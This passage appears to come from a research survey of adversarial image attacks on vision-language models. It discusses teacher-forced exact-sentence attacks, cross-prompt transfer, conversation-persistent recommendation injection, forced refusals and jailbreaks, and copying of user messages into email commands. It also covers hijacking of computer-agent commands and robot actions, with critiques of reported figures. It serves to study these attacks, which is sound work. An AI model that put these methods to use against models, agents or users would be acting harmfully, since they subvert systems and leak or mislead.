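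Free positions make the optimisation harder because the words before the next fixed one are not known in advance. With a complete caption, teacher forcing supplies the entire context. The first method handles free positions by considering only the three most probable candidates for each. The difficulty comes from tying words to particular positions after a gap. When Chen and colleagues required only that one to three keywords appear somewhere in the caption, between 96.0 and 97.5 per cent of attacks succeeded.

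The wording of the target can matter as much as its length. In a small test, Xu and colleagues tried to make three captioning models produce passive sentences and sentences with attributive clauses. Only Show-Attend-and-Tell produced the passive sentences, and none produced the clauses. They conclude that these systems can't vary their style as people can, though a few failed attacks don't prove that no image would have worked. The models were also trained on captions, most of them in the active voice. The language model inside a VLM is trained on a far wider range of text, so grammar alone is less likely to make a target unreachable. Unlikely continuations can still be hard to force, as in *Corrupted but Correct*, where PGD never got the second token of a three-token target to rank first.

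*Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (Fang, Fang and Wang, 2026) provides the most direct recent comparison of target wordings. It tests six short targets on Flamingo, including "I am sorry", "Too late" and "Metaphor". The average embedding similarity between output and target ranged only from 0.868 for "Metaphor" to 0.895 for "I am sorry". Those two targets also had the lowest and highest similarity on unaltered inputs, 0.403 and 0.443, so the attack raised similarity by about the same amount for both. Taken at face value, these results show that an odd target was no harder to force than a common one.

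There are several reasons to doubt this. Similarity is weak evidence of exact wording, and the attack also altered the prompt and had to work for many images. The gaps between the attack's scores for five of the six targets are also exactly the same on all four tasks. For instance, "Too late" is always 0.015 below "I am sorry". Separate measurements would almost never produce this pattern, so the table deserves little weight.

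The effects of a target's length and its predictability are also easy to confuse. *Attention Hijacking* includes a test on InternVL-2.5 with random, unordered lists of 20 to 100 words, which makes the targets both longer and less coherent. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare ordinary sentences with random lists of the same length in tokens, using the same images, budget and number of steps. They could also report each target's teacher-forced loss on the unaltered image, which takes one pass through the model and measures how unlikely the target was before the attack.

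## Experiments in which one perturbation must serve many prompts, images or targets

An attacker who posts an altered picture online usually can't choose what a user will ask about it, so the perturbation has to work for prompts the attacker has never seen. Some attacks also apply one perturbation to many pictures, or make it produce different sentences in different situations.

### Training on a set and testing on held-out cases

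For an attack of this kind, the attacker collects a training set $D$ of pictures and prompts and minimises the total loss over all of them:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{(x,q)\in D}\mathcal{L}\big(\delta;\,x,\,q,\,\hat y_{x,q}\big),\qquad |\delta_j|\le\varepsilon$$

Here $\hat y_{x,q}$ is the target sequence for picture $x$ and prompt $q$. If the attacker wants the same sentence every time, all the targets are identical. Computing the gradient over a large set is slow, so each step normally uses a small random batch. The attacker then measures success on held-out pictures or prompts, which were not used in the optimisation.

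The average loss on held-out cases gives a lower limit on the success rate. Under greedy decoding, an attack can fail on a case only if its loss is at least ln 2 (about 0.693). Since losses are never negative, an average of $m$ means that at most a fraction $m/0.693$ of the cases can have a loss that high. An average of 0.05 therefore implies an exact match on at least 92.8 per cent of cases. An average above 0.693 guarantees neither success nor failure on any share of them.

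### One sentence for every prompt

Bailey and colleagues trained their fixed-string images on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers written by an OpenAI language model. They attacked a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model from 2023 and tested each image on 1,000 held-out instructions. The table shows the share of exact matches for whole-image perturbations and for fixed and moving patches.

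| Budget, whole image | Exact match | Width of fixed patch | Exact match | Width of moving patch | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0% | 40 pixels | 0% | 120 pixels | 0% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 60 pixels | 95% | 160 pixels | 98% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 80 pixels | 100% | 200 pixels | 99% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 100 pixels | 100% | | |

Success jumps from zero to at least 94 per cent in all three cases, each time after the budget or the patch area roughly doubles. Rounding to whole pixel values can't explain all three jumps. It takes up a quarter of a 2/255 budget, but it hardly matters for a patch, whose pixels can take any of 256 values.

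Part of the jump probably comes from the exact-match criterion. Suppose the target has 15 tokens and each is independently correct 60 per cent of the time. The whole target would then appear for about one prompt in 2,000, so a test with 1,000 prompts would probably show no successes. A 94 per cent success rate requires each token to be correct 99.6 per cent of the time. Control over single tokens could therefore improve fairly gradually while exact match jumps from 0 to 94 per cent. The edit distances between the outputs at 2/255 and the target would show whether the outputs were near misses.

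The optimiser may also have failed at the small budget. Bailey and colleagues used the same learning rate for every whole-image budget, so a setting that suited 8/255 may have been too coarse for 2/255. They also tested nothing between 2/255 and 4/255, so the rise may be less steep than it looks. As with OpenFlamingo, a lack of bits is unlikely to explain the poor result at 2/255.

The fixed patch that reached 95 per cent covers about 7 per cent of the image, while the moving patch that reached 98 per cent covers about 51 per cent. A moving patch is harder to train because it has to work in thousands of positions, and shifting it by a few pixels changes the contents of every square it touches in the encoder's grid. Bailey and colleagues saw legible text and recognisable objects emerge in the moving patches. These patches may rely less on exact pixel values and more on content that the encoder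 detects wherever it appears.

The held-out instructions came from the same set as the training ones, so the result doesn't show what happens when users ask a different kind of question. The training set was large and varied, though, and most later studies used far fewer prompts.

### Making a few training prompts go further

Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, worked with ten training prompts by default. They found that going from one prompt to five helped a good deal, but that adding more after ten made little difference. Their Cross-Prompt Attack (CroPA) makes the prompts harder during training:

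$$\min_{\delta}\ \max_{\delta_q}\ \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\;q+\delta_q,\;\hat y)$$

The second perturbation, $\delta_q$, changes the prompt's word vectors. The attacker updates the image to make the target more probable and, less often, updates $\delta_q$ to make it less probable. This trains the image against a harder version of each prompt, which probably prepares it for other wordings. After training, the attacker discards $\delta_q$, and users type ordinary prompts.

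CroPA gave more exact matches than training on one or several unchanged prompts, on versions of Flamingo, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP at a budget of 16/255. All three models predate 2025. The main target was the single word "unknown", so these tests measure how many prompts one image works on rather than how long a sequence it can force.

In *Enhancing Cross-Prompt Transferability in Vision-Language Models through Contextual Injection of Target Tokens*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) make the target word more probable at the image and prompt positions as well as in the output. A language model computes probabilities for the next token at every position in its input, but ordinary generation only uses the ones after the prompt. Contextual injection also optimises the earlier ones, with placeholder characters standing in for the user's prompt. In the main experiments, the image positions had a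 weight of 0.36 in the loss, the prompt positions 0.24 and the output 0.40.

The table gives the average success over 21 one-word targets, again at 16/255.

| | One prompt | Several prompts | CroPA | Contextual injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 37.0% | 47.1% | 67.5% | 83.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 28.3% | 38.6% | 40.5% | 62.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.9% | 26.3% | 33.9% | 59.1% |

These may not be exact matches, because Yang and colleagues define success only as misleading the model and present "A dog in this image" as a good result for the target "dog". Their figures for plain training with several prompts also contain errors. The 21 targets fall into three groups of seven, so the overall rate should equal the mean of the three group rates. That mean is 33.6 per cent on InstructBLIP and 32.2 per cent on LLaVA-1.5, but they report 38.6 and 26.3. If the group rates are right, then on LLaVA-1.5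 CroPA was hardly better than plain training with several prompts.

*Revisiting CroPA* (2025), a later replication, confirms that CroPA beats the simpler baselines across various target texts.

It is less clear why contextual injection works. On BLIP-2, adding only the image positions gave a success rate of 48.7 per cent and adding only the prompt positions gave 44.7, about the same as training with several prompts. Adding both gave 83.5. Yang and colleagues conclude that attacking image and text contexts together is more effective, but this doesn't explain why each part did so little alone. Changing the placeholder from "@" to "!" raised success further, to 89.1 per cent.

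The studies disagree about whether the choice of target word matters. Luo and colleagues found that "metaphor" was much easier to force than "not sure", although a model would more naturally say the second. They conclude that success doesn't depend on a target's meaning or frequency, and *Revisiting CroPA* reaches the same conclusion. But one such pair can only show that the more natural target isn't always easier to force. In Yang and colleagues' results on BLIP-2, CroPA succeeded 82.2 per cent of the time for common objects and colours, but only 52.7 per cent for words such as "sure", "sorry" and "unknown". The gap may come from the model rather than the attack. When Yang and colleagues left the image unaltered and wrote "this image shows" and the target word before the question, BLIP-2 gave the target as its answer 74 per cent of the time for "dog" and 11 per cent for "unknown".

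A CroPA perturbation works only on the picture it was optimised on. When Luo and colleagues tested their perturbations on other pictures as well as other prompts, the success rate fell to nearly zero. They suggest optimising over more images, the approach used in the next experiments.

### Different sentences for different kinds of picture

In *Semantic Router*, Li and colleagues used one border or one set of corner patches to force a different exact sentence for each kind of picture, such as one for trucks and another for mountains. Average success on test images across LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 was 83 per cent with two targets of ten words each and 54 per cent with five targets of four words each. Even with single-word targets, success with the border on Qwen2.5-VL fell from 93 per cent for two targets to 31 per cent for nine.

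Li and colleagues' explanation, a shortage of capacity, already looked doubtful from the count of bits. Their results on training and test images suggest that it is at most part of the problem. These are the rates for the six-pixel border on Qwen2.5-VL:

| Number of targets | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 95% | 93% | 85% | 55% |
| Test images | 93% | 61% | 53% | 26% |

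With four targets, the border still worked on almost all the training images, so it had enough capacity. It failed on many new images because it did not reliably distinguish one kind of image from another. With eight targets, it no longer fitted the training images either. A wider border can also improve success on new images without fitting the training images better. On LLaVA-1.5 with four targets, widening the border from six to eight pixels lowered success on the training images from 97 to 94 per cent but raised it on the test images from 64 to 93 per cent.

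The number of training images matters for the same reason. With ten training images, the border scored 100 per cent on LLaVA-1.5 for those images and 10 per cent for new ones. With 50, it scored 96 per cent for the training images and 95 per cent for new ones.

Li and colleagues tested the harder case of similar pictures with frames from continuous videos, where the model had to give a different wrong instruction for each stage of a journey or a robot's task. Average success on test frames was 62 per cent for driving videos with five targets and 72 per cent for robot videos with two. On the driving videos, InternVL3 reached 100 per cent on the training frames but 61 per cent on the test frames. The test frames came from the same video sequences as the training frames, so the attack would probably succeed less often on a different road.

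Most of these tests used one fixed prompt. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues trained with 50 prompts and tested on ten others. Success on test images averaged 84 per cent on both Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, and 14 per cent on LLaVA-1.5. They suggest that the newer models are more vulnerable because training has tied their image and language parts more closely together.

Bailey and colleagues' results make it doubtful that the low score on LLaVA-1.5 reflects any special robustness in the model. Their images forced an exact sentence from an older LLaVA model for 99 per cent of unseen prompts, but they used one target instead of several and a training set about a thousand times larger. Either difference could explain the low score.

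The corner patches also generalised to new prompts better than the border did (about 92 per cent against 75 per cent on Qwen2.5-VL), although they have less than a quarter as many pixels. This too suggests that capacity is not the main limit.

### Whether later tokens are easier to force

Li and colleagues suggest that the rest of a target becomes easier to control once the model has produced its first words. Their results on Qwen2.5-VL allow a rough test. Success was 78 per cent for two 15-word targets and, with the border, 93 per cent for two one-word targets. If the first word of a long target was as easy to force as a one-word target, the other 14 words followed it in 84 per cent of cases (78/93). That averages 98.8 per cent for each later word, given that all the words before it were right, compared with 93 per cent for the first, so later words do look easier to force.

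But the result depends on the perturbation chosen for comparison. With the corner patches, the success rate for two targets was 98 per cent. The same calculation gives 98.4 per cent for each later word, which is hardly better than the rate for the first word. Later words rarely failed, but these figures don't show that the first word made them easier.

Even if later words are easier to force, the reason may be particular to this experiment. The perturbation has to make the model output the sentence that matches each kind of picture. The first word largely determines which sentence that is, and after that the preceding text is enough to identify the sentence to continue. An attack with a single target doesn't require this selection. The targets were also ordinary English sentences, so the language model could predict many later words without the image.

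The stuck second token in *Corrupted but Correct* is also evidence against a general rule. A later token can apparently be the hardest to force if the language model assigns high probability to a different token.

A better test would compare how often each target token ranks first with the altered image and with the original, given the correct preceding tokens. If a token already ranks first with the original image, the language model would produce it without the perturbation.

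### Whether a forced answer changes what the model reports seeing

An adversarial image can make a model answer "cat" to one question but still describe a dog when asked something else. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (September 2026) tests this on Qwen3-VL with 469 pairs of photographs. In each pair, the attacker alters one photograph, the source, and the other shows the target object.

*It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* compares two attacks. The output attack uses teacher forcing to make the model answer with the target's name when asked for the main object. The visual-token attack makes the vectors that the language model receives from the altered source resemble those from the target photograph, position by position, without using the model's output.

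The researchers then asked the model four questions about each altered image, in separate conversations. The model had to name the main object, describe the picture in one sentence, say whether the target was present, and say whether the source object was present. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the answers. The strict success rate required the model to name the target, say that the target was present and the source object was not, and give all four answers in valid language.

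At 4/255, the visual-token attack had a strict success rate of 38.2 per cent, and the output attack about 24 per cent. The output attack did better on the question it had trained on, getting the model to name the target, but much worse at changing the one-sentence description and making the model deny the source. For 44.3 per cent of the images, the model confirmed the target was present but either failed to name it as the main object or still reported the source. Forcing one answer therefore often changes other answers, but usually not all of them.

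The gap grew with the budget. At 16/255, the visual-token attack reached 72 per cent, while the output attack stayed at about 24 per cent. The study takes this as a sign that forcing the output doesn't remove the source from what the model sees. However, early stopping could easily explain much of the output attack's plateau. That attack stopped as soon as every token of the target name ranked first, whereas the visual-token attack always ran for 500 steps. Each step of the output attack moved a pixel value by at most 0.5/255, so an attack that stopped within eight steps would have produced the same image at 4/255 as at 16/255.

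The output attack was also trained on only one question. A natural next step would be to sum its loss over all the questions, with "yes" and "no" as targets for the last two. Without that comparison, the results show that an attack on one answer is narrow, but not that all output attacks must be.

The main version of the visual-token attack aligns both the final image vectors and the features that Qwen3-VL adds from three earlier depths of the encoder. At 4/255, aligning only the earlier features raised strict success to 50.1 per cent, while aligning only the final vectors lowered it to 12.6 per cent. An attack that ignores the earlier features leaves the language model with a good deal of information about the original picture.

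On video, more frames seemed to make it harder for the output attack to hide the source. At 2/255, the model denied the source in 51.6 per cent of cases at half a frame per second, but in 20.3 per cent at four frames per second. This trend is somewhat uncertain, because sampling at half a frame and at one frame per second selects the same four frames, yet the results differ by 11 points.

The visual-token attack changes more of the model's answers, but the attacker can choose only the target picture, not the wording of the model's description. The description sometimes mixes the target picture with the source photograph, as in one answer that placed the target's tabby cat on the source's stone steps. The method also failed to converge on LLaVA-1.5 within 500 steps, and nobody checked the judge's decisions against human ratings.

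### Persistence across a conversation

An image usually stays in the model's context for the whole conversation, so it can affect answers long after the user changes the subject. In *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, Schlarmann and Hein (2026) trained images that do not disrupt ordinary answers but make the model give a chosen recommendation when the user raises a particular topic, such as buying a phone.

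Their objective adds two log-probabilities, both of which the attacker wants to raise:

$$\log P(\hat y_{\text{normal}}\mid x+\delta,\,q_1)+\log P(\hat y_{\text{target}}\mid x+\delta,\,h_k,\,q_{\text{topic}})$$

The first makes the model give a normal answer to the opening question $q_1$. The second makes it give the target answer to a question on the chosen topic, after a conversation history $h_k$. During training, the history repeatedly grows from one exchange to several and then resets, so the attack can't rely on one length.

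The attack used a budget of 8/255 and 2,000 APGD iterations on Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. Training covered conversations of up to eight turns, but the tests went up to 27. The model also wrote new replies during each test, so the conversation history differed from the one in training. Some attacks still worked with more than 10,000 tokens between the image and the question on the chosen topic. They also worked on unrelated conversations absent from training, and rewording the questions lowered success only slightly. Qwen3-VL was generally more resistant than the older Qwen2.5-VL.

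For comparison, Schlarmann and Hein adapted their 2023 attack, which trains on one prompt and one target. It failed almost completely after the first turn, partly because their success criterion also requires that no earlier reply mention the target. The attack often broke that rule because nothing in its loss discouraged the model from giving the target answer to unrelated questions. But it also produced the target less often in response to the right question. Adding the normal first answer reduced the unwanted mentions, and training with longer histories kept the attack working over more turns.

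These results show that an image can keep steering a conversation, but they are weaker evidence about exact wording. A recommendation counts as a success if it contains a keyword, such as the phone's name, and none of the listed competing names or refusals. The models often added invented reasons, which would fail an exact match but might make the advice more convincing. Four people checked a sample of the successes and agreed with the keyword test every time, but they checked no failures, so the check can't show how many successes the test missed. Each scenario used only 20 images, so one image changes the success rate by five percentage points.

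## What different response tasks require

Many attacks don't need to force a whole sentence. To make a model deny that there is a clock in a photograph, the attacker mostly needs the answer to start with "No". Other attacks keep the model from ending its answer, or make it copy text the attacker has never seen.

The table compares such tasks at a budget of 4/255. The first three rows come from Bailey and colleagues' tests on one LLaVA model. The other rows come from Wang and colleagues' tests of VMA, with ranges across their four models.

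| Task | What the image must control | Sample | Counted as success | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Every token and the stop | 1,000 prompts | Exact match | 0% | 94% |
| Copied message | A fixed template around the user's own text | 1,000 prompts | Exact template with the message inside | 0% | 80% |
| False fact | No particular token | 20 questions | Answer fits the false fact, graded by hand | 0% | 0% |
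| False denial | One word, "No" | 518 images | Judge finds the answer wrong | 0.3–6.7% | 99.0–100% |
| Refusal | The opening words | 161 image and prompt pairs | Judge finds a refusal | 0–0.6% | 88.2–96.9% |
| Personal details | A short biography | 438 images | Judge finds private information | 0% | 70.8–99.1% |
| Caption instead of a category | A whole caption | 1,000 images | Judge finds a task mismatch | 24.1–81.4% | 85.5–97.6% |
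| Category or caption instead of an answer | A word or a caption | 1,000 images | Judge finds a task mismatch | 32.0–42.9% | 66.9–90.1% |
| Nonsense about a painting | Random tokens | 874 paintings | Judge finds the answer irrelevant | 0% | 78.3–90.4% |
| Very long answer | The end-of-sequence token | Not stated | Answer reaches 10,000 tokens | Not stated | Over 70% |

Some of VMA's sample sizes don't fit its percentages. It gives one false-denial rate as 0.34 per cent of 518 images, but one image in 518 is 0.19 per cent and two are 0.39. All the rates in that test fit a sample of 583. Several rates for the paintings also don't correspond to a whole number out of 874. The effects are so large that these discrepancies hardly matter.

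The results in the last column come from different tests, so they don't rank the tasks by difficulty. Bailey and colleagues' images had to work on prompts not used in training, and in the first row a single wrong character counted as a failure. VMA optimised each image for a known prompt, and GPT-4o counted any wording that met its criterion as a success. The order of the models also changes from task to task. LLaVA has VMA's highest rate for personal details and the lowest for captions in place of answers, while Phi3 has the highest for refusals and the lowest for paintings. To compare difficulty, researchers would have to use the same model, images and budget for every task, and count the steps until each required token ranks first.

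### One word, or the first few

In the false-denial test, Wang and colleagues asked about an object that was in the picture, so the right answer was always yes. GPT-4o's judgement is more informative here than in VMA's manipulation test, because the only wrong answer, no, is also the one the attacker wanted.

The paper prints twelve answers produced under attack, and all open by saying the object is not in the image. Half then add an explanation, which differs between models. For a photograph of an aeroplane, Phi3 described a drone, while Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-VL described abstract patterns on a blue background. The attack apparently fixed the opening, and each model generated its own continuation.

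*It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* showed with its output attack that a denial in reply to one question may not carry over to other questions. PA-Attack, another method in the study, disrupted the original object but did not replace it with the chosen one, and its strict success rate was zero at every budget.

Wang and colleagues do show some wrong answers that stayed the same when they reworded the question. At 16/255, LLaVA named the wrong skyscraper and the wrong inventor of the World Wide Web for two wordings of each question. A third pair of questions, about the American presidency after the 2024 election, is poor evidence because LLaVA answered "Joe Biden", and the version they cite dates from 2023 and might well have given that answer anyway. They don't print its answers with the unaltered image.

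The refusal test requires forcing slightly more than one word. All twelve printed refusals begin "I'm sorry, but I cannot provide", and the models again generate the rest. When the prompt asked for the answer to a simple sum, Phi3's output cited responsible AI practices and Qwen2-VL's claimed that the sum was not visible. These models already produce refusals, so a few forced words are probably enough to trigger one. At 8/255, the lowest success rate across the four models was 94.4 per cent. Control over the opening words can also make a model answer a request it would normally refuse, which researchers call jailbreaking.

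### Answers to a different question

In VMA's hijacking test, a user might ask for a category and get a caption. The high rates on unaltered images arise partly because the models sometimes give the wrong kind of answer without being attacked. When asked to put one unaltered photograph into a single category, Phi3 described a person standing in the rain with an umbrella, which the judge could reasonably call a mismatch.

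These baselines distort comparisons between models. For captions in place of categories, the share of mismatched answers rose from 81.4 to 97.6 per cent for Phi3 and from 24.1 to 85.5 per cent for Qwen2-VL. If the answers that were already mismatched stayed that way, the attack changed about 87 per cent of Phi3's remaining answers and 81 per cent of Qwen2-VL's, which reduces the gap between the two models from 12 percentage points to about six.

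The printed targets also match their images. The caption forced in place of a category accurately describes the woman with the umbrella. The attack therefore had to override the question but not the content of the image, which may be easier than forcing a sentence about an unrelated scene.

At the other extreme, the targets for the paintings were random tokens, which suit no picture. GPT-4o saw the prompt and the answer in this test but not the painting, so a fluent description of the wrong picture would probably have counted as relevant, and therefore as a failure to protect the painting. In the printed example, all four models begin with the same string of symbols and then repeat different fragments. They seem to share one target, so at most one of the four outputs can match it exactly.

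### Personal details that the attacker supplied

Wang and colleagues describe their privacy test as extracting or disclosing sensitive personal data. They gave each model a photo of a person and a prompt that asked for the person's name, age and background but also told the model to protect privacy. At 8/255, the judge found private information in at least 98 per cent of answers from every model.

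The information almost certainly came from the attacker. VMA raises the probability of a target sequence, so someone has to write the biography before the optimisation can start. In the printed answers for each of three photographs, all four models gave the same biography, word for word. Four separately trained models are very unlikely to have recalled the same facts in the same sentence.

The judge was given only the image and the answer, and had to decide whether the answer contained private information. It could not have detected that a name and birthplace were invented, and would have counted them as a disclosure. The disclosure rate of zero on unaltered images doesn't rule out invention either, because Wang and colleagues had selected images for which the models disclosed nothing.

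The results show that an adversarial image can make a model attach a prewritten biography to a stranger's photograph, which could cause harm if the biography is false. To test whether the model discloses private facts, researchers would have to leave those facts out of the target text. They could force an opening such as "This person's name is", let the model finish the sentence, and check the result against a record not used in the attack.

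### Copying text that the attacker has not seen

Bailey and colleagues' context-copying attack comes much closer to a real leak because it makes the model copy the user's message into an email command. The attacker knows the command's template but not the message, so the target sequence is different for every prompt.

In one example, Bailey and colleagues counted an output as a success when the model put "Assistant:" in front of the message. They counted an output that slightly changed the name of the email function as a failure, because the assistant's software would not recognise the command.

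| Limit on the image | Fixed sentence | Copied message |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% |
| Fixed patch, 60 pixels wide | 95% | 4% |
| Fixed patch, 80 pixels wide | 100% | 79% |
| Fixed patch, 100 pixels wide | 100% | 92% |
| Moving patch, 160 pixels wide | 98% | 0% |
| Moving patch, 200 pixels wide | 99% | 36% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

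The copying attack did worse than the fixed-sentence attack under every limit where either worked. Both failed at 1/255 and 2/255 and with the smallest patches. Bailey and colleagues attribute the gap to the complexity of the copying task, which requires the model to reproduce a template exactly and fill it with the right contents.

The amount of text is unlikely to be the reason, because the image doesn't have to store the message. The language model can read it in the prompt, and models of this kind are good at repeating text. But the image has to make the model start and stop copying at the right places, for messages of any length and content, and a mistake at either boundary can ruin the command.

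The drop from 80 per cent at 4/255 to 73 per cent at 8/255 is odd, since any image allowed under the smaller budget is also allowed under the larger one. With 1,000 test prompts, the difference is too large to be due to which prompts happened to be chosen. The optimiser probably found a worse image at 8/255, so differences of a few points between the other rows may not mean much.

The attack doesn't depend on the email format. Bailey and colleagues repeated it at 32/255 with five random photographs, each with its own template of four random dictionary words, two before the message and two after. The success rate averaged 90 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2 points. But all the messages were instructions from the Alpaca set, so these results don't show whether an image could extract a long document or an earlier conversation.

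Their Eiffel Tower attack, which must make LLaVA answer as though the tower were in Rome, needed much larger changes to the image. It succeeded on 5 per cent of questions with pixel changes limited to 8/255, 40 per cent at 32/255 and 85 per cent with no limit. This was far harder than forcing an exact sentence on the same model, even though no particular word was fixed. The image had to affect answers about rivers and nearby landmarks consistently, which forcing a fixed sentence does not require.

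### Answers that do not end

In a long-output attack, the attacker tries to keep the end-of-sequence token improbable at every step, whatever the model has written so far, and has no target sentence. The attacker does this to waste computing time, or the user's money if a service charges by the token.

Teacher forcing is a poor fit for making a model give a long answer, because the attacker doesn't know the text in advance. Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words*, make this objection to verbose images, an earlier method that lowers the probability of the end token and makes the output less predictable. That method computes its loss from a single pass through the model, and the answer may develop differently from what that pass indicated.

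Their own method, VTIA, has two stages. First, they train a small language model by reinforcement learning to write a prompt that makes the victim model's answer as long as possible. The reward is the number of tokens in the answer, so this stage needs no gradient from the victim. They cut a short piece from the prompt, often only two tokens, and repeat it until it fills the positions that image vectors normally occupy. In the second stage, they alter a picture so that its vectors point in nearly the same directions as those of the repeated tokens. This stage requires only the weights of the vision encoder and the part that connects it to the language model.

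The tests used 100 photographs at 8/255, with greedy decoding and a limit of 1,024 tokens. The last three columns give the share of answers longer than 1,000 tokens.

| | Average length, unaltered | Unaltered | Verbose images | VTIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 8 tokens | 0% | 91% | 100% |
| InstructBLIP | 12 tokens | 0% | 98% | 99% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 108 tokens | 0% | 42% | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL | 158 tokens | 1% | 70% | 100% |

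Random noise of the same size had no such effect. According to the paper, VTIA made BLIP-2's answers about 122 times longer and Qwen2-VL's about 6.5 times longer. Both models reached the limit on every image, so the multiples differ only because BLIP-2 normally writes very short captions.

At smaller budgets the attack seems to work fully or hardly at all. In a test that appears to use InstructBLIP, 36 per cent of answers passed 1,000 tokens at 2/255 and 77 per cent at 4/255, with average lengths of 380 and 793 tokens. If all of those long answers reached the limit, the rest averaged only about 20 tokens, compared with 12 for an ordinary caption from this model. Perhaps the model gets stuck in a repeating pattern, as in some of VMA's printed outputs.

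VMA's limit was ten times higher, so the two success rates aren't comparable. Wang and colleagues report that inference took over 200 times longer on DeepSeek-VL and 400 times longer on the other models. The slowdown is less extreme in their printed example, where answers about a photograph of a cat grew from 60–311 tokens to 10,000 and took 44 to 212 times as long.

Attackers without access to the target model's weights have lengthened its answers much less. In *VLMInferSlow*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) estimated gradients by adding random noise to the image and observing how the returned text and token probabilities changed. Their attack lengthened answers by 47 to 128 per cent on four fairly small models. Ordinary JPEG compression lengthened one model's captions by 29 to 36 per cent, so some of the increase can occur without an attack.

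### Commands to tools and computers

Some VLMs can call tools by sending commands to other software. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Misusing Tools in Large Language Models With Visual Adversarial Examples*, were among the first to use adversarial images to make a model call a tool of the attacker's choice. According to the survey *Safety of Multimodal Large Language Models on Images and Texts* (2024), they attacked LLaMA-Adapter V2, now an old model.

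In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked agents that operate a Windows computer. Such an agent takes a screenshot, and a program called a screen parser marks the buttons and text on it. A VLM reads the result and writes commands, which the agent's software runs. The attacker controls only one picture on the screen, either part of the desktop background or an image in a social media post, which covered about a seventh of the screenshot.

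In this set-up, the pixel values must also be whole numbers, the picture must still work after resizing, and the parser must not draw a box over it. Gradients cannot pass through the parser, so Aichberger and colleagues ran it first and optimised the picture on the screenshot it had marked.

The targets were two complete commands, 33 and 52 tokens long, and only an exact match counted. Aichberger and colleagues also considered steering the agent towards a goal and letting it write the command itself, but found that this often failed because the compromised agent couldn't put together a working program. The agent's software extracts commands from the model's output, so some answers with extra text might still have run, and exact match may slightly understate the danger.

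The table gives results for an agent built on the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision model. The first figure in each cell is for greedy decoding and the second is for sampling.

| | Desktop, 33 tokens | Desktop, 52 tokens | Post, 33 tokens | Post, 52 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one prompt and screen, new prompts | 91% / 66% | 78% / 33% | 57% / 31% | 100% / 46% |
| Trained on one prompt and screen, new screens | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
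| Trained on 12 prompts and 12 screens, new prompts and screens | 100% / 89% | 100% / 90% | 100% / 75% | 100% / 84% |
| The same, with another screen parser | 59% / 36% | 40% / 24% | 62% / 29% | 98% / 71% |

All the attacks succeeded on the prompt and screen they were trained on. They all failed on a new screen layout, but training on several layouts solved the problem. That training took 20,000 to 28,000 steps, compared with 600 to 3,000 for a single screen.

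Sampling greatly lowers the success rate of long commands. A success rate of 33 per cent on a 52-token command corresponds to an average probability of about 98 per cent per token. Aichberger and colleagues kept optimising until every target token had a probability above 99 per cent. When a 52-token command meets that threshold, sampling produces it at least 59 per cent of the time.

In a more realistic test, the agent first had to navigate to the social media site on its own. With greedy decoding, the attack succeeded on new screens 67 per cent of the time for the shorter command and 42 per cent for the longer one. At the highest sampling temperature, the agent failed to reach the site in four of five runs even without an attack. Someone who wants a useful agent would probably choose a lower temperature, which favours the attacker.

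### Robot actions

Vision-language-action models produce a robot's movements from a camera image and an instruction. Some represent each part of a movement, such as the motion along one axis, as a token. *UniTexture* (2026) targets one of these tokens at a time and leaves the others out of the loss. The targeted token can still depend on the action tokens before it, which the model generates itself.

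A wrong token would ruin a computer command, but if a robot model picks the token for a neighbouring value, the arm may still move almost as the attacker intended. Other robot models generate continuous movements without action tokens. For these, *UniTexture* sets a target value for one part of the movement over a series of steps. There are no tokens to match exactly, so the attacker can only try to get the movement close to the target.

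Many robot studies count any failed task as a successful attack. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a printed patch 18 centimetres wide cut a real robot arm's success rate from 72 to 12 per cent on one task and from 58 to 8 per cent on another. A robot can fail in many ways, so these results don't show that an attacker can choose what it does.

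The baseline success rate can be high here too. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports a 100 per cent attack success rate on the robot model OpenVLA when the attacker has full access to its weights. By the same measure, the success rate was 23.5 per cent with no patch and 39.5 per cent with an unoptimised patch. The study therefore also measures whether the robot made the intended movement, and reports high precision.

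Its demonstration on a real arm is more direct evidence of control. The arm was putting a slice of bread into a basket when the researchers placed a printed patch in the camera's view. The arm moved to the target position and stayed there, resumed its task when they took the patch away, and went back to the target position when they put the patch back.

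## Tests on models whose weights the attacker does not have

Developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models private, so an outside attacker can't compute gradients through them. Attackers therefore usually make the adversarial image on open models and hope that it also works on the closed one. This can often make a closed model describe the wrong subject. But the only direct attempt to transfer an exact sentence, which was between open models, failed completely.

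### An exact sentence on another model

Bailey and colleagues trained images to make LLaVA output their fixed sentence and tested them on BLIP-2. They also trained images on BLIP-2 and tested them on LLaVA. The success rate was 0 per cent in both directions.

In ensemble training, the attacker adds up the losses of several models and optimises one image for all of them. This is meant to make the image rely on weaknesses the models share, so that it also works on other models. An image trained on LLaVA and InstructBLIP produced the exact sentence for 99.8 per cent of test prompts on LLaVA, 80.6 per cent on InstructBLIP, and 0 per cent on BLIP-2, which was not used in training.

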